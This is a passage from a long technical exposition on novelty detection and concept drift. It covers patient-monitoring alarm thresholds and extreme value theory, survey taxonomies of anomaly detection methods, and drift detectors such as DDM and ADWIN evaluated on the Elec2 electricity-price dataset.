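| 2, fuel pressure | 57 | 61 | 57 | 62 |
| 2, light from carbon radicals | 57 | 60 | 57 | 60 |
| 2, all light | 57 | 45 (false alarm) | 58 | 59 |

Using probabilities detected the fault earlier in most cases and avoided the false alarm. But a window lasts 64 milliseconds, so the largest gain is about a quarter of a second, and the first run lasted less than six seconds. The test was also fairly easy, because both runs had the same deliberate fault and most of the fault data were far from the normal region.

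The second test used 3,000 sets of vital signs from 40 patients at a cancer hospital in Oxford. Ward staff had recorded heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and systolic blood pressure every four hours. The researchers trained the program on 500 normal sets and tested it on the other 2,297 normal sets and 203 abnormal ones. The standard one-class machine passed 90% of the normal sets and caught 92% of the abnormal ones. Adding probabilities raised these figures to 94% and 97%. The Gaussian mixture passed 82% and caught 91%.

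Even with the best of these results, about two alarms in five would be false, because passing 94% of the 2,297 normal sets leaves about 138 false alarms against about 197 correct ones. The 203 abnormal sets were those that the hospital's existing manual scoring had marked for senior staff to review. The test therefore shows how well the program agrees with the existing rules, but gives little evidence of whether it would have noticed a decline that the rules missed.

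The probabilities come from equal numbers of artificial normal and abnormal points, whereas about 7% of the real sets were abnormal. A value of 0.5 marks a reasonable boundary around the normal data, but it does not mean that the patient has an even chance of being ill.

### A threshold for a whole day

Bedside monitors traditionally sound an alarm when a single vital sign crosses a fixed limit. Clifton and colleagues cite a 1997 intensive care study by Tsien and Fackler in which 84% of alarms were judged false. Hugueny, Clifton and Tarassenko write in *Probabilistic patient monitoring using extreme value theory* that hospital staff typically ignore the alarms because so many are false.

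Part of the problem is arithmetic. Imagine a monitor that takes one reading a minute, with a threshold that a normal reading exceeds only once in 1,000 times. That sounds strict, but a day has 1,440 minutes. If the readings are independent,

P(no false alarm in a day) = 0.999^1440 ≈ 0.24

A healthy patient would get through only about one day in four without a false alarm. For a 95% chance of a day without one, the false-alarm probability p per reading must satisfy (1 − p)^1440 = 0.95, so p is about 1 in 28,000.

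The right alarm threshold depends on how many readings there will be. If the patient's normal heart rate follows a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the threshold for high heart rates has to rise from 111 to 120 for a 95% chance of a day without a false alarm, and to 124 for a 95% chance of a week without one. With one reading every four hours, as on the Oxford ward, a threshold of 111 would give a 99.4% chance of a day without a false alarm.

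The relevant question is how high the highest of 1,440 normal readings is likely to be, and extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such questions. If F(x) is the probability that one reading is at most x, then the highest of m independent readings is at most x with probability F(x)^m. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, set out the theory's central result. For almost any F met in practice, the distribution of the maximum approaches a single family of curves as m grows:

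H(y) = exp(−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)), where y = (x − c)/d

c and d give the location and spread of the maximum, and ξ describes how slowly the tail of F thins out. For a bell curve, ξ is 0 and the formula becomes exp(−exp(−y)). In the heart-rate example, c is about 112 and d about 2.6, so this healthy patient's most likely daily maximum is about 112, which is above the first threshold. Under this formula, 95% of daily maxima fall below 120, which agrees with the direct calculation.

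Roberts (1999), in *Novelty detection using extreme value statistics*, used the extreme values expected in normal data as the limit for defining abnormal events.

In reality nobody knows F, and a few hundred ordinary readings contain little information about an event that happens once in 28,000. One remedy is to set a high cut-off u and model only the readings above it. For nearly every F, the amount e by which such readings exceed u approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

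P(excess ≤ e) = 1 − (1 + ξe/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β is a scale. Say that 2% of a patient's readings are above 110 and that β is 3. If the tail thins quickly (ξ = 0), the 1-in-28,000 level is 129 beats per minute. If it thins slowly (ξ = 0.2), the level is 148. The estimate of ξ therefore matters a great deal, and it comes from few readings. A higher u leaves even fewer, while a lower u includes readings that the formula does not describe well.

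With four vital signs, it is unclear which reading is "highest", so the 2013 method ranks readings by their density under the model of normality and treats the one with the lowest density as the most extreme. This reduces each reading to one number, and the theory for single variables applies to the lowest densities.

Independence is harder to justify for a patient's readings, because the heart rate at 10:01 is usually close to the heart rate at 10:00. False alarms then come in clusters. With the first threshold, the average is still 1.44 a day, but more than 24% of days have none. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *An Extreme Function Theory for Novelty Detection*, consider one-by-one testing suitable for mammograms, which are separate objects, but not for vital signs. For vital signs, they make a single decision about a whole series of readings. Their model assigns probabilities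 to entire curves, and they then use extreme value theory to estimate how unusual the strangest of many normal curves should be.

With a higher threshold, however, a patient who is really deteriorating at 115 beats per minute no longer sets off the alarm. In the support vector study, Clifton and colleagues judge false alarms in monitoring to be far worse than misses, because other safeguards will probably catch what the monitor misses. That is plausible for an aircraft, which would have to land early after a false alarm. It is less convincing for a hospital ward, since they built a detector because staff can fail to notice a patient's decline.

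The corrected threshold also works only as long as the distribution of normal readings stays the same. If a new drug harmlessly raises this patient's average heart rate from 80 to 90, the threshold of 120 produces about two false alarms a day, more than the uncorrected threshold did before the drug.

### What to do about an alarm

An alarm means a reading does not fit the model of normality. A heart rate of 130 may come from an infection, pain or a loose electrode, and each needs a different response. If heart rate is the only input, the score is the same in all three cases. In the burner test, the researchers knew why the flame had become unstable because they had changed the fuel supply themselves, but an operator would have seen only a rising score.

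Bishop's use of novelty detection comes closest to including a response. When the input is novel, the engineer should distrust the network's output, whatever made the input novel. This prevents a mistake, but the engineer still doesn't know what is flowing through the pipe. A classifier trained on examples of each fault could name the fault, and Clifton and colleagues expect it to outperform a one-class method wherever enough examples exist. Researchers modelled only normal data because they lacked such examples.

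Some systems do revise their model. An engine monitor can retrain after every flight that the current model accepts as normal, which keeps it up to date as the engine ages. But the same rule could hide a fault. If a bearing wears slowly enough, each flight may be close enough to the last to pass, and the model would gradually learn to accept the worn bearing as normal.

Sudden changes raise the opposite problem. After an overhaul, an engine may vibrate differently and set off alarms on every flight even though it is in better condition. Clifton and colleagues note that engineers must then discard the old model and train a new one. A damaged engine may set off the same alarms, but then the engineers should keep the model and ground the aircraft. They can tell the two cases apart by checking the maintenance log, which is not part of the model's input.

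## How the surveys have defined and sorted novelty

Researchers in separate fields built detectors like those for mammograms, burners and patients, and gave them different names. From 2003 onwards, a series of surveys collected and sorted this work. The surveys are good evidence of what the field took novelty to be, because a survey writer has to define the subject before deciding which methods to include.

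Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2023), in *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection*, started from a search that returned 492 papers, followed up their references, and collected 56 self-described general surveys. They kept 25 after excluding 13 that contained plagiarism and others that were too thin to be useful.

### From odd members of a sample to unfamiliar data

The oldest definitions come from statistics. Hodge and Austin (2004), in *A survey of outlier detection methodologies*, adopt one that Grubbs gave in 1969, by which an outlier "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". It compares data only with other data. Grubbs's test does the same:

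Z = |x − mean| / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the whole sample, including the suspect value x. If four heart rates are 70 and a fifth is 200, the mean is 96, the standard deviation is 58, and the Z of the fifth is 1.79. If the fifth were 2,000, its Z would still be 1.79, because the suspect value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. In a sample of n values, Z can never exceed (n − 1)/√n. For ten values that is 2.85, so the common rule of flagging values more than three standard deviations from the mean would never flag any of them. Olteanu and colleagues describe the general difficulty, which statisticians call a chicken-and-egg problem because it would be easy to pick out the outliers given the true model, or to estimate the model given the outliers.

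Hawkins's definition of an outlier, which Olteanu and colleagues also quote, does mention causes. An outlier deviates so much that one suspects it was "generated by a different mechanism". But Hawkins made this idea precise by representing the mechanism as a probability distribution. An outlier is then either an extreme value from a distribution that produces many extremes, or a draw from a second distribution that contaminates the first.

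Machine learning defines novelty relative to training data rather than a sample. Markou and Singh (2003), in *Novelty detection*, define it as data of a kind absent from a system's training. They sorted methods by field, with statistical methods in one part of the review and neural networks in another. Hodge and Austin also sort by field, but they add a more useful distinction based on what is known about the data beforehand. Some methods use no prior knowledge and look for the most remote points in a fixed set of data. Others learn from labelled examples of both normal and abnormal cases. A third type learns only from normal cases, as the detectors for engines and patients did.

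In this literature, "accommodation" means fitting a model so that outliers hardly affect it. This is nearly the opposite of its other sense, revising a model after a change.

*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines anomalies as patterns that do not conform to expected behaviour. It distinguishes them from novel patterns, such as a new topic in a news group, which people typically add to the model of what is normal after detecting them. By this criterion, the overhauled engine is a novelty and the damaged one is an anomaly, even if both set off the same alarm.

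Chandola and colleagues also distinguish three types of anomaly. A point anomaly is odd by itself, such as an unusually large payment. A collective anomaly is a run of values that are each ordinary but odd together, such as an overlong flat stretch in a heart trace. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its circumstances. In their example, a shopper usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 in Christmas week, so a $1,000 week in July is an anomaly even though the shopper has spent that much before. To find it, a program has to compare the amount with the usual amounts for that time of year, and a person has to tell the program that the date is the context. Chandola and colleagues treat this choice as part of formulating the problem, before any detector runs.

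Ruff and colleagues keep these types and add a distinction between low-level and semantic anomalies, which matters for pictures and text. A cut in the weave of a carpet is a low-level anomaly, visible in the texture, while a dog among cats is a semantic one. Pixel by pixel, a dog can be closer to a cat with similar fur than some breeds of cat are to each other. A detector therefore needs a representation in which cats are close to one another, which Ruff and colleagues consider very hard to learn without labels.

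### Pimentel's five families

*A review of novelty detection* (Pimentel, Clifton and colleagues, 2014) defines novelty detection as the task of classifying test data that differ in some respect from the training data. Its grouping of the methods, the most durable so far, has five families based on how each method represents normality. Probabilistic methods, which estimate a density, and domain-based methods, such as the one-class support vector machine, which draw a boundary, both appeared in the heart-rate monitor example. The table shows how the five families correspond to the groups in two other surveys.

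| Pimentel's family | What raises the novelty score | Chandola and colleagues | Ruff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | a low density | statistical | probabilistic |
| Distance-based | distance from known examples | nearest-neighbour and clustering | distance-based |
| Reconstruction-based | error in rebuilding the input | spectral, and some neural networks | reconstruction |
| Domain-based | position outside a boundary | classification | one-class classification |
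| Information-theoretic | effect on the data's information content | information-theoretic | no group of its own |

**Distance-based methods** assume that normal examples lie close together. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest training example:

score(x) = minimum over i of ‖x − xᵢ‖

Suppose that a patient's normal readings of heart rate and temperature are (62, 36.6), (66, 36.8), (70, 36.7), (74, 36.9) and (78, 37.0), and that a method scores each new reading by its distance from the nearest normal one. A slightly fast pulse, (85, 37.0), scores 7.0, while a high fever, (70, 39.7), scores only 3.0. The method ranks the pulse as more anomalous because it counts a difference of one degree the same as a difference of one beat per minute. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation, 5.7 beats and 0.14 degrees, changes the scores to 1.2 for the pulse and 19 for the fever. Ruff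 and colleagues warn that without such preparation a variable with a wide range can mask anomalies in the others.

Rescaling does not help when some normal data are crowded and others are spread out. Suppose normal heart rates are 50, 51, 52 and 53 during sleep, and 80, 90, 100 and 110 during the day. A new reading of 57 is 4 away from its nearest neighbour and a new reading of 95 is 5 away, yet 57 is the unusual one. A local method divides each distance by the neighbour's own distance to its nearest neighbour, which gives 4/1 = 4 for 57 and 5/10 = 0.5 for 95. Olteanu and colleagues found that the surveys disagree about, among other things, how to separate local from global outliers.

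**Reconstruction-based methods** compress each input and then try to rebuild it. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, then

score(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

A model that learned to compress normal data should rebuild abnormal data badly. For example, two sensors that measure the same exhaust temperature normally agree, so a program can store only their average and use it to rebuild both readings. Readings of 600 and 602 are both rebuilt as 601, and the anomaly score, the sum of the squared errors, is 1² + 1² = 2. If one sensor drifts and the readings are 600 and 620, both are rebuilt as 610 and the score is 200.

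Principal component analysis works in this way, by keeping only the few directions in which the data vary most. An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same with curved shapes, by passing its input through a narrow middle layer. The method can miss an extreme reading if the sensors still agree with each other. If the exhaust has never been hotter than 650 degrees and the two sensors now show 900 and 901, the score is 0.5, which is lower than on an ordinary day. A density estimate would flag the reading.

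**Information-theoretic methods** measure how much a single item adds to the disorder of a dataset. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each value. Suppose that seven of eight payments are by card and one is by cheque. The entropy is 0.54 bits. Without the cheque all payments are alike and the entropy is 0, whereas without one of the card payments it rises to 0.59. The cheque is therefore the item whose removal simplifies the data most. No distance or density is involved, so the method suits categories such as means of payment. But its signal fades as the data grow. With one cheque among 1,001 payments, removing the cheque lowers the entropy by only 0.011 bits.

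The boundaries between the families are partly conventional. For a single bell curve, the negative logarithm of the density is the squared distance from the mean, apart from constants, so a probabilistic detector and a distance-based one rank readings identically. The one-class support vector machine becomes a density estimate at one setting of ν. This may be why, as Olteanu and colleagues report, surveyors agree fairly well on the types of outlier but still disagree on how to sort the methods.

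Hussein and Anwar (2025) nevertheless still use the five families in *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, and treat novelty, anomaly and outlier detection as interchangeable terms. They find that recent work on boundary methods mostly makes the boundary less sensitive to bad training data, combines it with features from deep neural networks, or speeds up the computation. Eleven years after Pimentel and colleagues, they still list limited ability to adapt to changes in the data distribution as a challenge.

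### When, where and how a process changed

The drift surveys, which developed alongside the novelty surveys, deal with adapting to an evolving distribution and sort their material differently. Gama and colleagues divide adaptive systems into components, such as the memory that holds recent examples and the detector that signals a change. Lu and colleagues add a stage they call drift understanding, which covers when the drift happened, how severe it is, and where in the data it lies. Hinder and colleagues similarly go on from detecting drift to locating and explaining it.

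For the loan example, the table gives the probability of each combination of applicant and outcome before any change, after the advertisement that attracted more self-employed applicants, and after the recession.

| Applicant and outcome | Before | After the advertisement | After the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| salaried, repays | 0.760 | 0.475 | 0.720 |
| salaried, defaults | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.080 |
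| self-employed, repays | 0.160 | 0.400 | 0.155 |
| self-employed, defaults | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.045 |

One measure of severity is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two columns. It is 0.30 for the advertisement and 0.045 for the recession. By this measure the advertisement is almost seven times as severe, although only the recession made the old model's estimates wrong. In the recession, 89% of the change occurs among salaried applicants.

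If the figures in the last column came from the new law that lets solvent borrowers cancel a debt, rather than from a recession, the answers to when, where and how severe would be the same. Yet a lender would want to respond differently, because the law, unlike a recession, may be permanent, and because income is less useful for predicting a default that the borrower has chosen.

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, review 15 methods and divide drift detectors by what they monitor. Learner-based detectors watch a classifier's performance, such as its error rate. They need labels, and they miss changes that have not yet hurt the predictions. Distribution-based detectors compare old and new data directly, need no labels, and raise more false alarms. In Khan and Sadaoui's notation, the usual definition of drift between times t and t + w is

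Pₜ(X, y) ≠ Pₜ₊w(X, y)

The two sides of the formula can be compared only if they describe the same X and the same y. When the bank's file gains an eighteenth column, there is no earlier distribution of that column for the left side. When some borrowers take payment holidays, the formula works only after somebody has added payment holidays to the list of outcomes and given them a past probability of zero.

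Some of the surveys' examples go beyond the formula. They illustrate real drift with a model that predicts illness from symptoms when new strains appear. If doctors treat a new strain as the same disease, P(disease | symptoms) has changed. If they give it a new name, the list of diseases has grown, and adjusting the old probabilities cannot add that name. The surveys also mention buyers who adopt new payment methods such as mobile wallets, which may add a value to an existing column or require new columns. All of these count as drift under the definition.

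### What a model of normality takes as given

Olteanu and colleagues sum up novelty detection with Aggarwal's textbook remark that virtually all outlier detection algorithms "create a model of the normal patterns" and score each point by its deviation from them. This description fits all five of Pimentel's families, including those with no explicit probabilities. In the nearest-neighbour method, for example, the model is the stored examples.

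Every such model describes only what someone has already decided to record. Hodge and Austin observe that the methods generally turn data into vectors, which are lists of attribute values, and measure how close they are. Chandola and colleagues note that most techniques treat each record as unrelated to the others. So if one patient on a ward infects another, a detector that scores each set of vital signs separately cannot represent the connection.

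A neural network learns its own features, but each learned feature is still a function of the original input. One of the two axes in Ruff and colleagues' classification is whether the feature map is fixed in advance or learned. A learned feature can combine pixels into something like whiskers, much as STAGGER combined sixteen facts about a chessboard into a seventeenth, but it can't represent a cat's weight if the picture doesn't determine it.

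New classes are a more genuine exception, because a category absent from training is a structural change that the surveys do treat. Yang and colleagues include open-set recognition, in which a classifier has to recognise its known classes and reject inputs from any other. Only the set of categories is open, though, and the form of the inputs stays the same. Rejecting an input is also much less than learning what the new category is.

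### How different, and how often

Marsland, who also surveyed the field in the early 2000s, asked how different an input must be to count as new and how often it must recur before it stops being new. Setting a threshold addresses only the first question. Most detectors have no setting for recurrence, so they treat a strange reading as just as new the hundredth time it appears as the first.

Marsland's Grow When Required network, which Hodge and Austin include in their survey, stores a typical input in each node and tracks how often that node has responded. The network adds a node when even the best-matching one is too far from a new input and has already had plenty of chances to adjust. A separate setting controls each condition. The new node represents that kind of input, which becomes familiar as it recurs.

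Hussein and Anwar describe a similar test for a new class. The unusual items must resemble each other, differ from the known classes, and outnumber a minimum that experts set for each application. Three odd sets of vital signs might be errors, while thirty that look alike suggest a condition that nobody had listed. Recurrence is evidence of a lasting change, but it doesn't show whether the change is welcome, since a damaged engine also vibrates on every flight.

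### Data that no available model explains

An anomaly score measures how badly an item fits one model, but the item may fit another model well. Kittler, Christmas and colleagues (2014), in *Domain anomaly detection in machine perception*, therefore proposed a stricter definition of an anomaly. A domain, such as televised tennis, has a set of models of its objects, events and rules, and a domain anomaly occurs when none of them can explain the data. For a program that reads English text, the letter q is an outlier under the model of o but fits the model of q. An Arabic letter fits none of the program's models, so it is a domain anomaly.

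An ordinary classifier does not reveal such cases, because it only divides probability among the classes it was trained on. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and an input has a density of 10⁻⁹ under A and 10⁻¹² under B. The input is very unlikely under both, yet the classifier assigns A a probability of 99.9%.

Kittler and colleagues look for disagreement between two parts of a system instead. One part labels each component separately and the other uses the context. In speech recognition, a person may clearly pronounce a name that is missing from the vocabulary. The part that recognises single sounds is confident, but the part that fits sounds into known words has to choose different ones. Background noise, by contrast, would make even the single sounds uncertain. Their measure of disagreement is

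Δ = ½ (|P̃(a) − P(a)| + |P̃(b) − P(b)|)

where P̃ holds the probabilities from one part and P those from the other, and a and b are their respective favourites. If one part gives "b" a probability of 0.9 and "p" 0.1, while the other gives "b" 0.2 and "p" 0.8, then Δ is 0.7. They preferred this to an older measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if one part rules out a possibility to which the other gives a chance of one in a hundred.

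The system also checks the quality of the data and compares distributions over time. Kittler and colleagues combine these signals to tell causes apart. A low likelihood in a clear picture suggests an unknown object, so the system should learn a new model, while a low likelihood in a blurred picture only calls for a warning. They sort domain anomalies into new components, new configurations of known components, and both at once. These categories come closer to describing structural change than anything in the five families. They concede that a drift signal may mean either that the old models only need adjusting or that the domain's content has changed and requires new models.

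They tried parts of the design on a program that follows singles matches on video. It has more than 15 modules, which find the court, track the players and the ball, and keep the score. They then showed it doubles. The footage covered three singles matches and two doubles matches, with more than five hours of play in all.

The first difference is the number of players. Line judges and ball boys also move, so the program can't just check for two moving people. Instead, it compares the distribution of the number of moving people per frame with the one it learned from singles. One stretch of play was usually enough to detect doubles, and pooling several stretches detected it every time. But the men's singles match had a much noisier picture than the other two. When Kittler and colleagues used that match to set the thresholds, the thresholds were too loose and the program missed some doubles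 play. When they used it as the test, the program raised false alarms until it pooled more than nine stretches.

The second difference is the court, which is wider in doubles. When a ball lands between the singles and doubles sidelines, the module that labels each bounce classifies it as out, but the players carry on. If at least four more legal exchanges follow, the module that applies the rules infers that the point had not ended, and the program flags the disagreement as an anomaly. Kittler and colleagues had the program ignore bounces within about 15 pixels on either side of a line, because it could not locate them reliably. It then raised no alarms on unseen singles play. It detected 7 of 44 anomalies in one doubles match and 3 of 7 in the other.

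Missing most of the bounces matters little for detecting that the game has changed, because a few clear contradictions are enough. The test was also favourable because the designers knew how doubles differs from singles and described two checks that bear on those differences. The method depends on contradictions, and the blocks whose hidden weight nearly matched their size would produce no contradiction, only apparent noise.

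Kittler and colleagues wanted alarms like these to start a process of learning the new game, but their experiment covers only the alarms. Afterwards, the program still had a model of the singles court, which treats a shot into the tramlines as out even when it is good in a doubles rally.

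## Drift detectors on electricity prices from New South Wales

The tennis program could raise an alarm when singles turned into doubles, but the alarm did not change its model of the game. In research on data streams, where records arrive one after another, an alarm usually triggers a response. The program tracks a classifier's errors, and when they suggest drift, it replaces the classifier with a new one trained on recent records. FLORA2 did something similar with thresholds set by hand. Since 2004, researchers have tried many detectors that use statistical tests instead, often on the same record of Australian electricity prices.

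### The Elec2 data

Michael Harries described the dataset now called Elec2 in a 1999 technical report. It has 45,312 records from the wholesale electricity market of New South Wales, one for every half hour from 7 May 1996 to 5 December 1998. Eight columns give the date, the day of the week, the half-hour period, the price and demand in New South Wales, the price and demand in neighbouring Victoria, and the scheduled transfer of electricity between the two states. The label to predict is UP or DOWN, depending on how the New South Wales price compares with its average over the last 24 hours, so slow trends in the price hardly affect it.

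The data form a long, real series in time order, yet are small enough for any computer to process. Drift was also expected, because demand follows the seasons and the weather, and because the market expanded to adjacent areas partway through the record. The expansion let one region sell its surplus to another, which damped extreme prices. R Documentation's *The ELEC2 Data Set*, the manual page for one copy of the data, lists the expected drift as an appealing property. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, counted more than 40 drift experiments that used Elec2, and *AIBL* (2026), which presents a learner that stores past cases, still uses it.

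Nobody has a list of the drifts in Elec2. The first researchers to run a drift detector on it wrote that they did not know when drift occurred, or whether it did. *AIBL* gives no recovery times for Elec2 because the drift times are unknown.

### DDM and the running error rate

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) presents the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which relies on a result from learning theory. While the distribution stays the same, a learner's error rate should fall as examples accumulate, so a marked rise suggests that the distribution has changed.

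After i predictions, DDM computes the share of errors so far, p, and its standard deviation, s:

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and compares every new p + s with two lines:

warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

When p + s reaches the warning line, the program starts to set new records aside. If p + s falls again, the program treats the warning as a false alarm. If p + s reaches the drift line, the program trains a new classifier on those records and drops everything older. DDM works with any classifier, because its only input is whether each prediction was right.

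Suppose that a classifier has made 80 errors in 400 predictions, so p is 0.20 and s is 0.02. If p + s has never been lower, the warning line is 0.24 and the drift line is 0.26. The concept then changes, and the classifier gets half of its new predictions wrong. The overall error rate climbs slowly because the 400 old predictions still count, so p + s reaches the warning line after 29 new records and the drift line after 62. With half-hourly prices, 62 records take 31 hours, and the new classifier starts with the 34 records since the warning.

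A longer history makes DDM slower to detect a change. After 4,000 predictions with 20% errors, the same jump would take about 176 records to trigger an alarm, much as STAGGER recovered more slowly after long training. DDM can also miss a small change. If the error rate rose from 20% to 25% after 400 records and stayed there, p + s would never get above about 0.252, apart from chance variation, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

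Drift can occur without raising the error rate. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) describes artificial data in which the true concept rotates at a constant speed. A learner that adjusted after every record made fewer and fewer errors during the rotation because it was catching up with the concept, so DDM would have had no rise in errors to detect.

Gama and colleagues first tested DDM on artificial data with known changes. On a version of STAGGER's blocks, it cut a decision tree's final error rate from 26.5% to 1.6%. For Elec2, they trained a tree on the earlier records and tested it on the last day or the last week. They compared DDM's choice of training data with two simple choices and with the best starting point they found by checking more than 130 against the test answers.

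| Test period | All earlier data | Last year only | DDM's choice | Best starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day | 18.7% errors | 12.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Last week | 23.5% | 24.7% | 19.9% | 19.0% |

The last day has only 48 records, so 10.4% is five errors and 12.5% is six. For the last week, training on the records DDM selected led to 67 errors, against 79 for training on all earlier data. This result is firmer, but it still covers only one week. The selected records began on 16 September 1998, more than a year after the market had expanded. The table is evidence that these records were useful for training, but not that the market changed on that date.

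### ADWIN and the many ways to cut a window

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, in 2007. It replaces DDM's running total with a window of recent results, in which 1 stands for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. After each new record, the program tries cutting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compares the error rates of the two parts. It signals drift if they differ by more than

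ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The user chooses δ, which limits the probability of a false alarm. After an alarm, the program drops old results until no cut produces a difference above the threshold. The window grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't need to fix its length in advance or write rules for it like FLORA2's.

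The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its true mean. If either part is short, m is small and the threshold is high. The logarithm is there because the program makes many comparisons. A window of 1,000 results allows 999 cuts, and each is another chance of a false alarm, like each of the 1,440 daily readings of a bedside monitor. (Khan and Sadaoui describe m as the harmonic mean of the two lengths, which is twice the m defined here. The inequality needs the smaller value.)

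In the same example, with 400 old results at 20% errors and new ones at 50%, ADWIN has to detect a difference of 0.30. With δ at 0.002, its threshold is 0.39 after 50 new records and falls below 0.30 after 95, so it is slower here than DDM, which needed 62. ADWIN would also miss the small rise from 20% to 25%, because with only 400 old results its threshold never falls below about 0.148. In return, it corrects for the number of comparisons, whereas DDM checks its lines after every record without such a correction.

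Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the results are independent, which is doubtful for errors on electricity prices.

### Repeating the last label

Žliobaitė tested a rule on Elec2 that ignores every input column and predicts that the next label will be the same as the last one. About 58% of the labels are DOWN, so if they were independent, the rule would be right 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). It was right 85.3% of the time because the price tends to stay above or below its daily average. At this rate of agreement, an average run of identical labels lasts about three and a half hours.

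The rule benefits from the usual way of evaluating stream learners, called test-then-train or prequential evaluation. For each record, the program predicts the label, receives the true label and learns from it before moving to the next. The score is the average accuracy over the whole stream. This procedure uses every record for both testing and training and keeps the time order, but it also gives the program the previous label before each prediction.

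Žliobaitė ran a range of adaptive classifiers on Elec2, and only two of them beat the last-label rule. Of 17 published results on the data, 11 scored below the rule, including Kolter and Maloof's pool of voting learners, at 80.8%. The highest published accuracy was 89.6% for DDM, which Gama and colleagues measured on the last day's 48 records.

A further experiment showed why accuracy is a poor measure of a drift detector on such data. Žliobaitė took a program that predicts the most common label since its last restart, and made random alarms trigger the restarts. Without restarts, it always predicts DOWN and is right 58% of the time. More frequent alarms give higher accuracy, although they have nothing to do with drift. With a restart after every record, the program becomes the last-label rule and reaches 85%. If the same labels came in random order, restarting after every record would reduce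 the accuracy to 51%.

Bifet, one of ADWIN's inventors, reached a similar conclusion in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), whose title echoes Hand's paper on loan models. He argues against the common practice of replacing the classifier at every alarm and then judging the detector by the resulting accuracy, because a procedure that does not detect change at all can also raise accuracy in this setting.

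*Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports that its model's error rate on Elec2 settled at about 14.6%, without the abrupt rises in Gama and colleagues' error curve, and suggests that the model's ability to adapt may explain the difference. That explanation may be right, but the model's error rate is almost the same as the last-label rule's, which is 14.7%.

### Detectors against blind resets

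Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, compared drift detectors with simpler methods on 11 data streams, using test-then-train evaluation and default settings. They tested each detector with two classifiers. Naive Bayes estimates how typical each column's value is of each label and treats the columns as unrelated. A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as records arrive. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on Elec2. With blind resets, the classifier started from scratch every 60 records (30 hours), regardless of the data.

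| Response to drift | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 80.2% |
| DDM | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| ADWIN | 82.3% | 83.9% |
| Blind reset every 60 records | 86.3% | 86.0% |

On this run the last-label rule, which uses none of the columns, scored 84.8%. Both detectors improved naive Bayes but left it below that score, while blind resets raised it above. The probable reason is the one Žliobaitė identified. A classifier that has seen at most 60 records depends heavily on the labels of the last few hours, and those labels predict the next one. For the Hoeffding tree, DDM and blind resets scored almost the same.

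An adaptive random forest had the best score on Elec2, 88.3%. It is a group of Hoeffding trees that vote, each with its own drift detector. When a tree does badly, the program replaces it with one it has been training in the background. Another online forest, without detectors, scored 85.0%, but the two forests differ in other ways as well, so it is hard to credit the detectors with the whole gap.

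The adaptive forest's lead also depended on fresh labels. When Gower-Winter and colleagues let it learn only once every 50 records, its accuracy on Elec2 fell to 81.1%. An ordinary random forest, rebuilt every 50 records from only the latest 50, scored 81.9%. The delayed setup may be closer to what a real forecaster faces, and such a delay would also make the last-label rule less accurate.

### The window dilemma

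Gower-Winter and colleagues see a deeper problem than the choice of test data. A detector cannot directly measure the distribution at any one moment, so it splits a window of records and treats each part as a sample from a single distribution.

Suppose the average of some quantity climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over a window of 100 time steps. If the detector cuts the window in the middle, it compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5. If it cuts at step 90, the averages are about 4.5 and 9.5. The later cut gives a good estimate of the present but a poor one of the start, and a cut at step 10 does the opposite. Every cut gives a difference of about 5, half the true change. After a sudden change, a cut at the point of change would separate the two distributions, but placing it there requires knowing when the change happened, which the detector is supposed to find. Gower-Winter and colleagues call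 this the window dilemma.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also argue that drift detection is ill-posed. A detector reports whether drift has occurred, but on real data nobody can check whether it is right. Researchers therefore treat improved accuracy as evidence of successful detection, which Gower-Winter and colleagues call a fallacy. Successful detection may improve accuracy, but so can other things, such as frequent retraining on autocorrelated labels.

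Papers describe the drift in Elec2 differently. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) treats 2 May 1997 as the date of a known sudden drift, while *Drift Estimation with Graphical Models* (2021) reports six periods of drift. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) found that their detector clearly improved accuracy on Elec2, but they could not tell whether it was detecting abrupt changes or an accumulation of gradual ones.

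"Ill-posed" still seems too strong for the statistical question. Whether two stretches of results have different error rates is well defined, and ADWIN's formula gives a test with a known limit on false alarms if the results are independent. The objection is much stronger against inferring from such a difference that the market changed at that point. Gower-Winter and colleagues themselves write that detection is not pointless. They want researchers to move from asking when drift happened to asking where in the data it lies and how it unfolds, which Lu and colleagues also recommended in their survey.

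### Where a detector is worth having

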